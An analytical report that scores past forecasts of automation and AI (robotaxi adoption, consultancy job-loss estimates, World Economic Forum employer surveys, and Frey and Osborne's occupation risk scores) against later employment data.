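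Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November 2026, about 46% more than in December 2025 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At that rate, the fleet would take about 23 years to reach 28 million. Growth may well speed up. Waymo operates in 15 US metropolitan areas and plans to expand its fleet fivefold (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*), but even that would give it only about 22,000 vehicles.

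The delay is partly due to self-driving cars' difficulty with unusual events, as the recalls illustrate. Waymo's cars had driven into closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. California had banned them from freeways only days before the recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Fred Baker, an engineer at Cisco, had warned in the 2014 canvassing that automated systems handle the events they are designed for but struggle with others. Each unusual event may be rare, but a car that drives everywhere will meet many of them.

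Industry leaders could be even more optimistic than the Forum's panel. In 2019, Elon Musk forecast that over a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year, according to a reader's comment that Electrek highlighted.

### Auditors, pharmacists and company directors

Three quarters of the panel expected AI to perform 30% of corporate audits by 2025. Auditors did use AI by then, for example to read contracts and find unusual transactions, but people still planned the audits, weighed the evidence and signed the opinions, so the forecast was wrong. If the Forum had asked about audits that use AI, the forecast would probably have been right, with a Brier score of 0.06 instead of 0.57. But the Forum put the item under the heading "AI and White-Collar Jobs" and wrote about AI replacing functions that people perform, which supports counting only audits that AI performs itself.

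The score for the robotic pharmacist forecast depends on the definition. In 2011 the University of California, San Francisco, announced a hospital pharmacy where robots picked, packaged and dispensed pills. If that counts, the event happened four years before the survey and the forecast scores 0.02. If a robotic pharmacist must also do a pharmacist's professional work, such as checking prescriptions and advising patients, without a human pharmacist in charge, the United States had none by 2025 and the score is 0.75. Respondents could have answered that it had already happened, but their average date was 2021. Most either had not heard of the hospital or expected a more capable machine.

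It is also unclear whether the prediction of an AI director came true. Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced in 2014 that an algorithm had joined its board, although the law did not recognise it as a director. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund announced in 2025 that an AI system had a vote on its board. The panel's score is 0.30 if either case counts and 0.20 if neither does, a small difference because the panel was so divided.

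### What the Brier scores show

The squared error is (0.782 − 0)² = 0.61 for the driverless cars and (0.731 − 1)² = 0.07 for the tax, which a government did collect. The average over the 15 resolvable items is 0.59, more than twice the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Answering "no" to everything would have averaged 0.07.

Even if all six unresolvable items counted as having happened, the panel would still do worse than a person who always answered "no". Its average score over the 21 items would be 0.44, compared with 0.33 for that person.

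But, as with Pew's question, a share of respondents is not a probability. If all 816 respondents had thought an event 55% likely by 2025, the published share would have been 100%. If the event then failed to happen, the share would score 1.00, while the respondents' beliefs would score only 0.30.

The respondents may therefore have been less overconfident than the table implies. Suppose that everyone who named a date by 2025 thought the event at least 50% likely by then. Under the most favorable assumptions, those who were wrong had put the chance at exactly 50%, and everyone else had held the most accurate probability consistent with their answer. The average score would then be about 0.19, slightly better than answering 50% every time. So many people are unlikely to have been undecided about so many events, but the Forum's data can't rule it out.

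### How leaving out "never" changed the dates

The Forum calculated its average dates only from people who thought that an event would happen at some point. The Japanese surveys also excluded experts who answered "will not be realised" from their average dates. The Forum's appendix states this about its own averages and gives the share who answered "never" for each item. It also mentions the alternative of giving "never" an arbitrary value such as 50.

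If that means 50 years, the effect is easy to calculate. For the AI director, 30.5% of respondents answered "never", and the rest gave an average date of 2026, which was 11 years away. Including everyone gives:

0.695 × 11 + 0.305 × 50 ≈ 23 years

The average date moves from 2026 to 2038. The same calculation for the other AI and automation items changes much less:

| Tipping point | Answered "never" | Published average | Average with "never" as 50 years |
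|---|---|---|---|
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 3.2% | 2021 | 2022 |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 5.1% | 2025 | 2027 |
| Driverless cars are 10% of US cars | 1.0% | 2026 | 2026 |
| First AI on a corporate board | 30.5% | 2026 | 2038 |

Counting "never" as 50 years is arbitrary, and using 100 would make the average dates later. A median avoids this problem because "never" answers can be ranked after the latest date. Only 45% of respondents expected an AI director by 2025, so the median for that event would fall after 2025.

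Only 1% of respondents answered "never" for driverless cars, the lowest share for any of the 21 events, so leaving out those answers can't explain the error in that forecast.

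## Consultancy models and employer surveys

Some of the consultancies' best-known job figures were not forecasts. McKinsey's 800 million lost jobs came from the fastest of several scenarios for 2030, and PwC's 30% was an estimate of what machines could technically do. Gartner and Forrester did forecast job losses for 2025, and both forecasts were far too high. Employers also overestimated automation. In 2018 they expected machines to do 42% of the work by 2022, but a later survey in the same series put the share at 34%.

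### From tasks to jobs

Futurists and technology experts mostly judged the effect on jobs directly. Consultancies tended to calculate it from data about what people do at work. McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, explained one of the most detailed models in two reports from 2017, *A Future That Works* and *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*. The model has four steps:

1. Analysts rate tasks. McKinsey's analysts split about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities, such as greeting customers and processing sales. They compared what each activity requires with what machines could already do, using 18 abilities that range from recognising patterns to moving around.
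2. They add up the hours people spend on activities that machines could do. This gives the technical potential, which McKinsey put at about half of all paid working time worldwide.
3. They assume a speed of adoption, which in McKinsey's model depends partly on how soon a machine costs less than the worker.
4. They convert the hours into jobs, then add the jobs that a growing economy would create, for example because richer households spend more and older people need more care.

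Half of all working time is not the same as half of all jobs. McKinsey found that existing technology could take over every activity in fewer than 5% of occupations, but at least 30% of the activities in about 60% of them. The model therefore needs a rule for turning parts of many jobs into a number of whole jobs. McKinsey multiplied the share of hours by the size of the workforce. In its middle scenario, machines take over 15% of working hours by 2030:

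0.15 × 2.7 billion workers ≈ 400 million jobs

This rule can exaggerate job losses. In the invented example, it would predict 180 lost jobs among the 300 invoice clerks whose firms bought the software, but those firms cut only 100.

### How much the speed of adoption matters

McKinsey ran its model with different assumptions about how fast technology would improve and spread. It also estimated that growth and investment could create between 555 million and 890 million jobs by 2030. Part of that total depended on countries spending more than usual on things like infrastructure and housing. Subtracting the displaced jobs from the low and high estimates gives these results:

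| Scenario for 2030 | Hours machines take over | Jobs displaced | Net effect with 555 million new jobs | Net effect with 890 million new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | Almost none | About 10 million | +545 million | +880 million |
| Middle | 15% | 400 million | +155 million | +490 million |
| Fastest | 30% | 800 million | −245 million | +90 million |

All three scenarios start from the same estimate that existing technology could do half of all work, but the number of displaced jobs differs by a factor of about 80. Even the positive results don't necessarily mean lower unemployment, because the world's labour force is also growing.

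The scenarios also differ in how soon machines gain new abilities, so a simpler example helps isolate the effect of adoption. Suppose a product that can do half of an occupation's work goes on sale in 2020 and, as McKinsey assumed, takes 5 to 16 years to reach half of its possible users. It would then be doing a quarter of the occupation's work by 2025 if adoption were fastest, or by 2036 if it were slowest.

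McKinsey's scenarios cannot be checked until 2030, and even then checking them will be hard because nobody measures what share of the world's working hours machines have taken over. The range is also so wide that almost any outcome would fit. That width fairly reflects how little anyone knew in 2017, but it gives little help to a government deciding how many people to retrain.

### How a range became a headline

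Journalists made McKinsey's scenarios sound more certain than they were. Robotics 24/7's *Robotic Automation to Supplant 800 Million Jobs Worldwide by 2030* (2017) states that between 400 million and 800 million jobs "will be automated by 2030". That range starts at McKinsey's middle scenario and omits all slower ones.

The headline of Futurism's *McKinsey Finds Automation Could Eradicate a Third of America's Workforce by 2030* also changes the meaning. McKinsey had written that up to a third of American workers might need to learn new skills and change occupations, and people who do that still have jobs. The article itself describes McKinsey's worldwide figure of 375 million more accurately, as people who could end up changing jobs or learning new skills.

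An earlier McKinsey report, *Disruptive Technologies* (2013), also estimated potential economic impact, so it can't be scored as a forecast. It put the potential impact of software that can do knowledge work at $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year by 2025, equivalent to the output of 110 million to 140 million full-time workers. As a forecast, this would look too high, since world output per worker grew no faster in 2025 than it had before the pandemic.

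In *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (2023), McKinsey estimated that technology could take over 60% to 70% of working time, up from half in its earlier work. It also moved its midpoint estimate for when half of today's work would be automated about a decade earlier, to 2045. In 2017 it had given 2027 as the earliest year in which machines might understand language as well as a typical person, and the 2023 report changed this to 2023. McKinsey had therefore been too cautious about what AI would be able to do, unlike most forecasters of job losses, who overestimated how many jobs would be lost and how soon.

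### Three waves of automation

The accounting and consulting firm PwC attached dates to its estimates of how much work could technically be automated. Its *Will robots really steal our jobs?* (2018) used data on the tasks of more than 200,000 workers in 29 countries. It counted a job as at high risk if PwC's model gave it at least a 70% probability of automation. The share of such jobs ranged from 22% in Finland and South Korea to 44% in Slovakia.

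PwC expected automation to come in three overlapping waves. The percentages below are running totals from the press release, PwC's *What jobs first at risk from automation?*

| Wave | Typical tasks | Date | All jobs at high risk | Women's jobs | Men's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Calculations, analysis of structured data | Early 2020s | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Augmentation | Filling in forms, moving goods in warehouses | Late 2020s | 19% | 23% | 16% |
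| Autonomy | Driving, building, other manual work | Mid-2030s | 30% | 26% | 34% |

The figures depend heavily on the method. A job counts as high risk only if its estimated probability of automation is above 70%, so a small change to the model can move many jobs across the line. In 2016 three economists working for the OECD used this threshold and an international survey of workers, and found that only about 10% of jobs were at high risk. PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017) used the same threshold and survey with what it called a more refined version of their method, and estimated 30% for the United Kingdom and 38% for the United States.

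PwC wrote that these numbers rest mainly on technical feasibility, and that costs, laws and the way firms are organised could keep actual automation lower. It also expected new jobs to broadly offset the losses. Its forecast that there would be no mass technological unemployment by the 2030s is on track. The 3% figure for the early 2020s can't be scored, because nobody can observe whether a job was "at high risk".

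The order of the waves is easier to check, and it has been fairly accurate so far. PwC expected machines to analyse data and help with clerical work before they drove vehicles or worked on building sites. In 2026, AI is common in offices and driverless vehicles are still rare. But PwC also put software that acts and adapts by itself in the third wave, and AI agents were already doing this in offices by 2026.

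PwC's findings on education have held up less well. It called the differences between education levels its starkest result, estimating that about 12% of UK graduates' jobs were at risk of automation, compared with 46% of jobs held by people who had left school with few qualifications. Language models have since turned out to be good at graduates' work. Graduates may still be safer in the long run, as PwC argued, because senior staff make judgements and supervise the machines.

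### One job in three

In October 2014 Peter Sondergaard, head of research at the technology research firm Gartner, told a conference that one in three jobs would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines" by 2025 (Barajas 2014, *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*). Computerworld reported that he also expected software to move into financial analysis and medical diagnosis.

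Sondergaard's claim has at least three versions:

- At the conference he spoke of a third of all jobs. This was wrong. In the United States alone, it would have meant machines taking over about 50 million jobs.
- Silicon Republic's *The Interview* (2015) reports the claim as a third of existing knowledge workers' jobs. This was wrong too, since the US payroll records show growth even in the occupations most exposed to AI.
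- According to Channel Daily News (2014), Gartner clarified that its predictions were more about a changing relationship between people and machines. Read this way, the forecast is too vague to be wrong.

The clarification has some merit, because "converted" could mean changed rather than lost. Gartner (2014) also predicted a surge in specialised jobs, such as integration specialists and risk professionals, in a release from the same conference. But Sondergaard followed the forecast by saying that digital businesses need less labour, so listeners had good reason to think he meant job losses.

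Three years later Gartner was much more optimistic. In December 2017, Gartner (2017) forecast that AI would eliminate 1.8 million jobs in 2020 and create 2.3 million, and that the net gain would reach 2 million in 2025. We cannot tell whether the forecast was right. A net gain of half a million is about 0.015% of the world's jobs, far too small to detect in employment data even in a normal year, and the ILO estimated that 114 million fewer people were in work in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than in 2019.

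The same release included a forecast that AI would harm manufacturing most up to 2019. US factories employed more people at the end of 2019 than at the end of 2017, although AI could have held back their hiring.

In another release, from May of that year, Gartner (2017) predicted that by 2022 smart machines "may replace" highly trained professionals in tasks within medicine, law and IT. This forecast could hardly fail, because one narrow task in each field would be enough to fulfil it. Machines were doing such tasks by 2022. In 2018, US regulators approved software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The prediction was right, but hospitals and law firms could learn very little from it about how many professionals they would need.

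### Forrester's shrinking estimates

Forrester, another research firm, distinguished jobs lost from the net change in employment more clearly than Gartner had. In 2015 it forecast that automation would replace 16% of US jobs by 2025 and create new ones equal to 9%, a net loss of 7%. In 2017 it forecast the same net loss by 2027, with 17% of jobs lost and a 10% gain. It had also predicted in 2016 that AI would eliminate 6% of US jobs by 2021, starting with areas such as transport and customer service.

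Forrester's forecast of a net 7% job loss for 2025 was wrong. That is about 11 million jobs, but fewer than 8 million Americans were unemployed that year. If automation had removed that many jobs, the economy without it would have employed more additional people than were looking for work. Some could have come from outside the labour force, but more than 80% of people aged 25 to 54 already had a job.

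Gross displacement is harder to check, but TechFinitive's *Is AI coming for your job?* guesses that AI might explain at most 10% of roughly 1.1 million recent US layoffs, or about 110,000 jobs. Forrester's 16% amounts to some 25 million. The comparison is rough, since layoffs leave out jobs that firms never refill, and Forrester counted ten years of every kind of automation. Still, ten years of AI-related layoffs at that rate would total only about 1.1 million.

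The forecast for 2021 is easier to reject because AI couldn't yet do enough transport or customer service work to eliminate 9 million jobs. Driverless taxis served only a small part of Arizona that year, and ChatGPT wasn't released until late 2022.

Forrester has lowered its estimates since then. By 2022, according to TechFinitive, Forrester expected 7% of jobs to be lost by 2032 and new jobs to nearly make up for them. In its latest forecast, AI and automation will remove about 6% of US jobs by 2030 and strongly influence a fifth. Forrester analyst JP Gownder now doubts that AI caused many of the layoffs companies blame on it. He says clients tell him they are cutting staff because of AI, but nine times out of ten they have no finished AI application to do the work.

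The table sorts the statements by what their publishers claimed:

| Publisher | Statement | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2013 | Software could do the work of 110–140 million people by 2025 | Potential | Not resolvable |
| McKinsey, 2017 | Machines take over 0–30% of working hours by 2030 | Scenarios | Not yet due |
| PwC, 2018 | 3% of jobs at high risk by the early 2020s | Potential | Not resolvable |
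| PwC, 2018 | No mass technological unemployment by the 2030s | Forecast | Not yet due, on track |
| Barajas, on Gartner, 2014 | Machines take over one in three jobs by 2025 | Forecast | Wrong |
| Gartner, May 2017 | Machines may replace professionals in some tasks by 2022 | Possibility | Right, but very easy to meet |
| Gartner, December 2017 | AI removes 1.8 million jobs and creates 2.3 million in 2020 | Forecast | Not resolvable |
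| Forrester, 2015 | Net loss of 7% of US jobs by 2025 | Forecast | Wrong |
| Forrester, 2016 | AI eliminates 6% of US jobs by 2021 | Forecast | Wrong |
| Forrester, 2017 | Net loss of 7% of US jobs by 2027 | Forecast | Not yet due, off track |

### What employers expected to cut and create

The World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs reports instead surveyed employers about their own plans. In theory, employers should know more than outsiders, because they decide whom to hire and which machines to buy.

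Personnel and strategy executives answered the surveys. The 2016 edition covered 371 companies with more than 13 million employees, in 15 countries and regions. The 2018 edition covered 313 companies with more than 15 million employees, in 20 economies.

The Forum extrapolated its headline job totals from the answers of a few hundred companies. In 2018 the companies expected to lose 0.98 million jobs and gain 1.74 million by 2022. The Forum applied these trends to workers in large non-farming firms worldwide and arrived at 75 million jobs lost and 133 million created, about 76 times the companies' own figures. It advised readers to treat the totals with caution, partly because they covered only some of the world's workers.

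The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* estimates global job changes from a survey of 1,043 companies, most of which have at least 500 employees. According to its appendix, each company names up to five main occupations that it expects to grow, up to five that it expects to shrink and up to five that it expects to stay stable, and estimates the size of the changes. The Forum averages the answers for each occupation and multiplies the result by the ILO's estimate of how many employees do that work worldwide. If companies expect a net fall of 20% in an occupation with 10 million employees, the Forum counts 2 million lost jobs.

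This calculation has several weaknesses. The first average is a simple mean, so a company with 600 employees counts as much as one with 600,000. The ILO data contain no occupational figures for China, so the Forum assumes that China's mix of occupations matches the global pattern. The totals also leave out informal workers, who make up more than half of the world's workforce. The companies' answers were good enough to cover only occupations that employ 1.18 billion of the roughly 2.76 billion employees.

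The published forecasts changed direction several times:

| Edition | Period | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–2020 | 7.1 million | 2.0 million | −5.1 million |
| 2018 | 2018–2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2020–2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | 2023–2027 | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2025–2030 | 92 million | 170 million | +78 million |

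Expected job losses rose tenfold between the first two editions, partly because the reports counted them differently. The 2016 report added up broad groups of occupations, such as office work or manufacturing, and counted only the net change in each. If a group lost 3 million jobs in some occupations and gained 2 million in others, the report counted a loss of only 1 million. Later editions looked at individual occupations, so they captured many more of these losses and gains. The editions also covered different countries and numbers of workers, so comparing their totals can't show whether employers became more pessimistic.

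None of the forecasts that have come due can be scored with confidence. The 2016 edition predicted a net loss of less than 0.3% of employment in the countries covered, which other changes could easily hide. The United States gained millions of jobs between 2015 and 2019, for example, while China's workforce shrank as its population aged. The Forum did correctly predict a decline in office and administrative work, which it expected to account for two thirds of the losses. The number of such jobs in the United States has fallen since 2015, although total employment has grown.

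### How much work machines do

The Forum also asked employers how work is divided between people and machines. The answers give a better test because the Forum repeated a similar question in later editions. In 2018 employers estimated that machines did 29% of the work in their industries, measured in hours. They expected that share to reach 42% by 2022 and 52% by 2025.

| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Expected share |
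|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% in 2022, 52% in 2025 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% in 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% in 2027 |
| 2025 | 22%, plus 30% shared with people | 34% in 2030, plus 33% shared with people |

Employers answered the 2023 survey around the end of 2022, so its 34% figure is well timed for checking the first forecast. That forecast was 8 percentage points too high, while a no-change forecast would have been 5 points too low. The Forum noted in its 2023 report that automation had risen by only one point since 2020 and that employers had lowered their expectations.

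Scoring the forecast for 2025 is harder because the Forum changed the question. Earlier editions divided all work between people and machines. The 2025 edition added a third category for work that people and machines do together. Employers said that people mainly did 47% of tasks, technology mainly did 22%, and the two shared 30%. The result depends on how much of the shared work counts as the machines':

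| Shared work credited to machines | Machines' share in 2025 | Error of the 2018 forecast | Error of a no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | +30 points | +7 points |
| Half | 37% | +15 points | −8 points |
| All | 52% | 0 points | −23 points |

The forecast was exactly right if machines get full credit for all the work they helped with. Giving them full credit is hard to justify, because employers in 2018 had to divide the work between people and machines, and someone who edits an AI model's draft has done part of the work. The forecast was more accurate than a prediction of no change only if machines get more than about 62% of the credit for shared work. The most reasonable conclusion is that the forecast was wrong, but by an uncertain amount.

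These percentages are also executives' impressions, since no company timed its staff and machines. Different companies answered each survey, so the rise from 29% to 34% could partly reflect who took part. Part of the apparent error may come from executives guessing differently about the present.

### Why the forecasts were too high

Commercial interest may explain why consultancies publicised striking numbers better than it explains the errors in the forecasts. Gartner sells advice to the people who run companies' technology, and a client who expects a third of jobs to vanish has a reason to buy it. In its 2018 report, PwC told many businesses to start investing now for the later waves. But Gartner had the same interest in 2017, when it forecast a net gain in jobs, and so did Forrester when it cut its estimates. The Millennium Project's volunteers had no software or consulting to sell, and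 their forecast of world unemployment was also far too high.

Relying on large firms is a serious problem for the Forum's job totals. A multinational with its own technology department can automate sooner than a small shop, and the Forum acknowledges that its survey doesn't cover small businesses or informal work. But this can't explain the error about machines' share of work, because the forecasts and the later estimates both came from large employers. These employers overestimated how much work machines would do at companies like their own.

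Short-range forecasts were also too high. In 2018 employers expected machines' share of work to rise by more than 3 percentage points a year over the next four years, but it rose by little more than 1. They may have known their plans well but underestimated how long it takes to carry them out, because reorganising work around new software can take years even when buying it is quick. Most businesses now use AI in at least one function, but that can mean a single chatbot.

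Employers now expect the share of tasks that technology mainly does by itself to rise from 22% to 34% by 2030, about 2.4 points a year. That would be about twice the rate between 2018 and 2022, though the technology they are buying is far more capable than it was then.

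## Occupations rated for automation risk

In 2013 Frey and Osborne scored 702 US occupations for automation risk and put 47% of American jobs at high risk. Occupations with high scores have since tended to grow more slowly than others, so the ranking had some predictive value, but it added little to an older classification of routine jobs. Many people read the 47% as a forecast of job losses, and as a forecast it was far too high. The scores also put writing and software development among the safest occupations, but AI has turned out to be good at both.

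### From 70 labels to 702 scores

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation and rates the abilities it requires. Their method has four steps:

1. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop at Oxford, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if the best existing equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. Taxi drivers, cashiers and accountants got a 1, while surgeons, lawyers and clergy got a 0. The pair labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.
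2. They picked nine O*NET ratings for things that machines found hard, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation.
3. They trained a statistical model to predict the labels from the nine ratings.
4. They used the model to score all 702 occupations, including the original 70. Scores above 0.7 counted as high risk and scores below 0.3 as low risk. High-risk occupations employed 47% of US workers in 2010, medium-risk ones 19% and low-risk ones 33%.

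The model turns the nine ratings into a single number, *f*, and then converts that number into a probability:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a score of 50%, an *f* of 2 gives 88%, and an *f* of −2 gives 12%. The model, a Gaussian process classifier, estimates *f* for an occupation by comparing the occupation's ratings with those of the labelled occupations, giving the most weight to the most similar ones. It can pick up combinations that a simpler model would miss, for example if originality matters only in jobs that also involve persuading people.

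Frey and Osborne tested the model 100 times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and using it to predict the labels of the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the first higher about 89% of the time, compared with 83% for a simpler model. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were correct. The model could have scored just as well if the labels had wrongly marked all legal work as safe from automation.

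Some of the model's scores contradicted the researchers' labels. The researchers labelled waiters 0 (not automatable) and surveyors 1 (automatable), but the model gave waiters a score of 94% and surveyors 38%. Frey and Osborne saw this as an advantage because the model could correct mistaken labels, but its score for waiters looks like an error. Waiting tables is one of the largest occupations in the United States, and all of its jobs counted towards the 47% of US employment rated at high risk.

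Coelli and Borland doubt the labels. Accountants were labelled 1, for automatable, although their O*NET tasks include interviewing staff and advising managers. The researchers who assigned the labels also had to assume that the necessary data were available, but gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Coelli and Borland add that technology experts may tend to overrate the effects of technology, which would fit the Millennium Project's result for 2020.

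### What the 47% did and did not claim

The 47% is a share of jobs, not an average probability. Maids, with a score of 69%, didn't count towards it at all, and aircraft mechanics, with 71%, counted in full. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share with other cut-offs, and also with scores from a simpler model that they trained on the same labels:

| Cut-off for high risk | Frey and Osborne's scores | Simpler model |
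|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% of jobs | 58% of jobs |
| 70% | 48% | 54% |
| 90% | 31% | 38% |
| 95% | 17% | 31% |

Their figure at the 70% cut-off is one point above the original because they used slightly different employment data. There is no strong argument for one cut-off over another, and depending on the choice, the headline figure could have been anywhere from a sixth to nearly two thirds of American jobs.

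Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". The estimate left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs. The period they gave runs to about 2033, but the 47% figure cannot be proved right or wrong because it is a claim about technical potential.

Other passages in "The Future of Employment" read more like a forecast. Frey and Osborne treated their scores as a rough timeline with two waves of automation. In the first, machines would probably replace most transport and logistics workers, most office support staff and many factory workers. A "technological plateau" would follow while engineers worked on the harder problems. So far the first wave has not happened as predicted, since most trucking and office support jobs still exist.

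Coelli and Borland argue that Frey and Osborne's method produced the shortage of occupations with middling scores, which Frey and Osborne took as a sign that automation would slow down after the first wave. A model of this type pushes scores towards 0 or 1, especially when its examples are split about evenly between the two labels, as they were here (37 of the 70 had one label). The shortage is therefore weak evidence about when engineers will solve the remaining problems.

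### The three bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne argued that, given enough data, machines could already do almost any task unless it involved one of three engineering bottlenecks. They thought jobs that depended heavily on the abilities machines lacked would probably stay with people for the next decade or two.

| Bottleneck | Why machines struggled in 2013 | O*NET ratings used |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Robots had trouble with clutter, irregular objects and recovering from mistakes, such as dropping something | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space |
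| Creative intelligence | Nobody could define a valuable idea clearly enough to program it | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Computers couldn't read emotions as they happened and lacked common sense | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others |

Coelli and Borland found that occupations requiring more manual dexterity have higher risk scores, even though dexterity was supposed to protect jobs from automation. Manual dexterity averages 36 in the high-risk occupations and 22 in the low-risk ones. Roofers scored 90%, and watch repairers and people who sew by hand scored 99%. This is probably because manual jobs tend to require less originality and persuasion, the two abilities that actually lowered risk scores in the model.

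The model unluckily gave little weight to the bottleneck to automation that has eased least, and relied on the two that have eased most. Robots still can't do general housework in an ordinary home, which the Japanese panels had expected them to do by 2018, whereas language models have made rapid progress on writing and conversation.

Employment data are modest evidence for the theory over the scores. From 2013 to 2018, employment in the third of jobs that need the least perception and manipulation grew about 6 percentage points less than in the middle third. But employment in the third that need the most did not grow fastest, so the pattern is far from clear.

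### Did high-risk occupations grow more slowly?

Since Frey and Osborne didn't forecast employment, the fairest test of their ranking is whether occupations with high scores did worse than the others. Coelli and Borland ran this test on 701 US occupations from 2013 to 2018. Jobs in the high-risk group grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% in the rest. Across the full range of scores, an occupation scored at 100% grew 6.6 percentage points less than one scored at 0%. The difference was statistically significant, but the scores explained only about 2% of the variation in growth between occupations.

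Coelli and Borland then compared the scores with a method from 2003, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine (rule-based) and whether they are manual or mental. Employment in routine mental work, such as clerical and sales jobs, grew by about 1%, while employment in the other three groups grew by 11% to 12%. The four groups alone explained about 8% of the variation. Once they controlled for these groups, the effect of the scores shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Whether a job was routine mental work was therefore a better guide to its employment growth than its score.

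One reason is that the two methods overlap. About 81% of routine mental jobs were in the high-risk group, compared with 12% of non-routine mental jobs. The scores did worse where they differed from the older method. Personal care aides, for example, do non-routine manual work and scored 74%, but their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in five years.

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) found a larger gap across 21 countries, with employment growing by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones from 2012 to 2019. Its risk estimates came from Nedelkoska and Quintini, two other OECD researchers who had adapted the Oxford method. But employment rose in all the countries, and those with more jobs at risk in 2012 did not do worse overall. The risk scores therefore gave some indication of which occupations would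 grow slowly but did not help predict which countries would lose jobs.

The most recent test covers the arrival of generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared US employment in 2019 and 2024:

| Frey and Osborne's rating | Occupations | Average change in employment | Occupations that shrank |
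|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 36 | −3% | 21 |
| Moderate risk | 18 | −6% | 11 |
| Low risk | 16 | +8% | 8 |

The result for these 70 occupations doesn't test Frey and Osborne's whole list of 702, because the 70 come only from the top and bottom of another ranking. Tomlinson and colleagues used 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could help with or do. They listed the 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest, and Broady and colleagues could match 70 of those 80 to Frey and Osborne's list. The occupations in between are missing, including truck drivers, cashiers, accountants and nurses.

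The averages are also sensitive to single occupations because each occupation counts equally, whatever its size. Without fashion and other models, whose employment rose by 131%, the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as for moderate risk. Growth of 55% among prosthodontists, a small dental specialty, raised the low-risk average considerably. The median change among low-risk occupations was close to zero, and half of them shrank. The pandemic also disrupted employment during the period. These figures are therefore weak evidence that low-risk occupations did better, and no evidence that moderate-risk occupations did worse than high-risk ones.

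Individual occupations show that workers could learn little from the scores. The table combines the original scores with changes in employment calculated by Michael Handel, in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and by Broady and colleagues. The earlier period begins five years before the Oxford study.

| Occupation | Score | Change, 2008–2018 | Change, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
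| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% | −51% |
| Paralegals | 94% | +14% | n/a |
| Forklift and industrial tractor drivers | 93% | +1% | +28% |
| Personal financial advisers | 58% | +30% | +29% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | +32% | −7% |
| Computer programmers | 48% | −41% | n/a |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | +49% | −9% |
| Lawyers | 4% | +9% | n/a |

An occupation can shrink as predicted for reasons unrelated to its automation-risk score. Telemarketing employment halved in both periods, but the Bureau's researchers attribute most of the first fall to caller ID and do-not-call registers. They attribute the expected decline in programming jobs mostly to offshoring. Employment of application developers, whom the statistics count as a separate occupation, rose by 83% in the same decade.

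### Was 47% the right level?

Read as a forecast of jobs lost within 20 years, the 47% figure would have required job losses without precedent in recent US history. Handel calculates that losses on roughly this scale would mean employment falling by a quarter every decade. From 1999 to 2018, only about 15% of occupations shrank that fast, and they held 9% of all jobs in 1999. Around 80 occupations lost more than 45% of their jobs, a total of 4.4 million, or 3.8% of all US jobs in 1999. Trade and offshoring caused some of those losses.

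Handel also followed 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had named as examples. Their combined employment grew by 7.5% from 2008 to 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6% for all US jobs. These figures test popular examples, not the 702 scores. Because Handel treats the 47% as a forecast of job losses, the historical comparison is stronger evidence against the headline than against the study.

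Other researchers questioned the 47% as an estimate of technical potential. Frey and Osborne had scored whole occupations, as if everyone with the same job title did the same work. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn instead used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with those tasks, then used the result to predict a score for each worker, a method PwC later adapted. A bookkeeper who spent half the week with clients could score lower than one who only entered figures. Only about 9% of jobs scored above 70%, both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD countries.

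Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, applied a similar approach to more detailed occupations in 32 countries. They put 14% of jobs above a 70% risk of automation and another 32% between 50% and 70%. Konstantinos Pouliakas, an economist at Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, used a separate survey of workers and estimated in a 2018 paper that about 14% of adult employees in the EU faced a very high risk.

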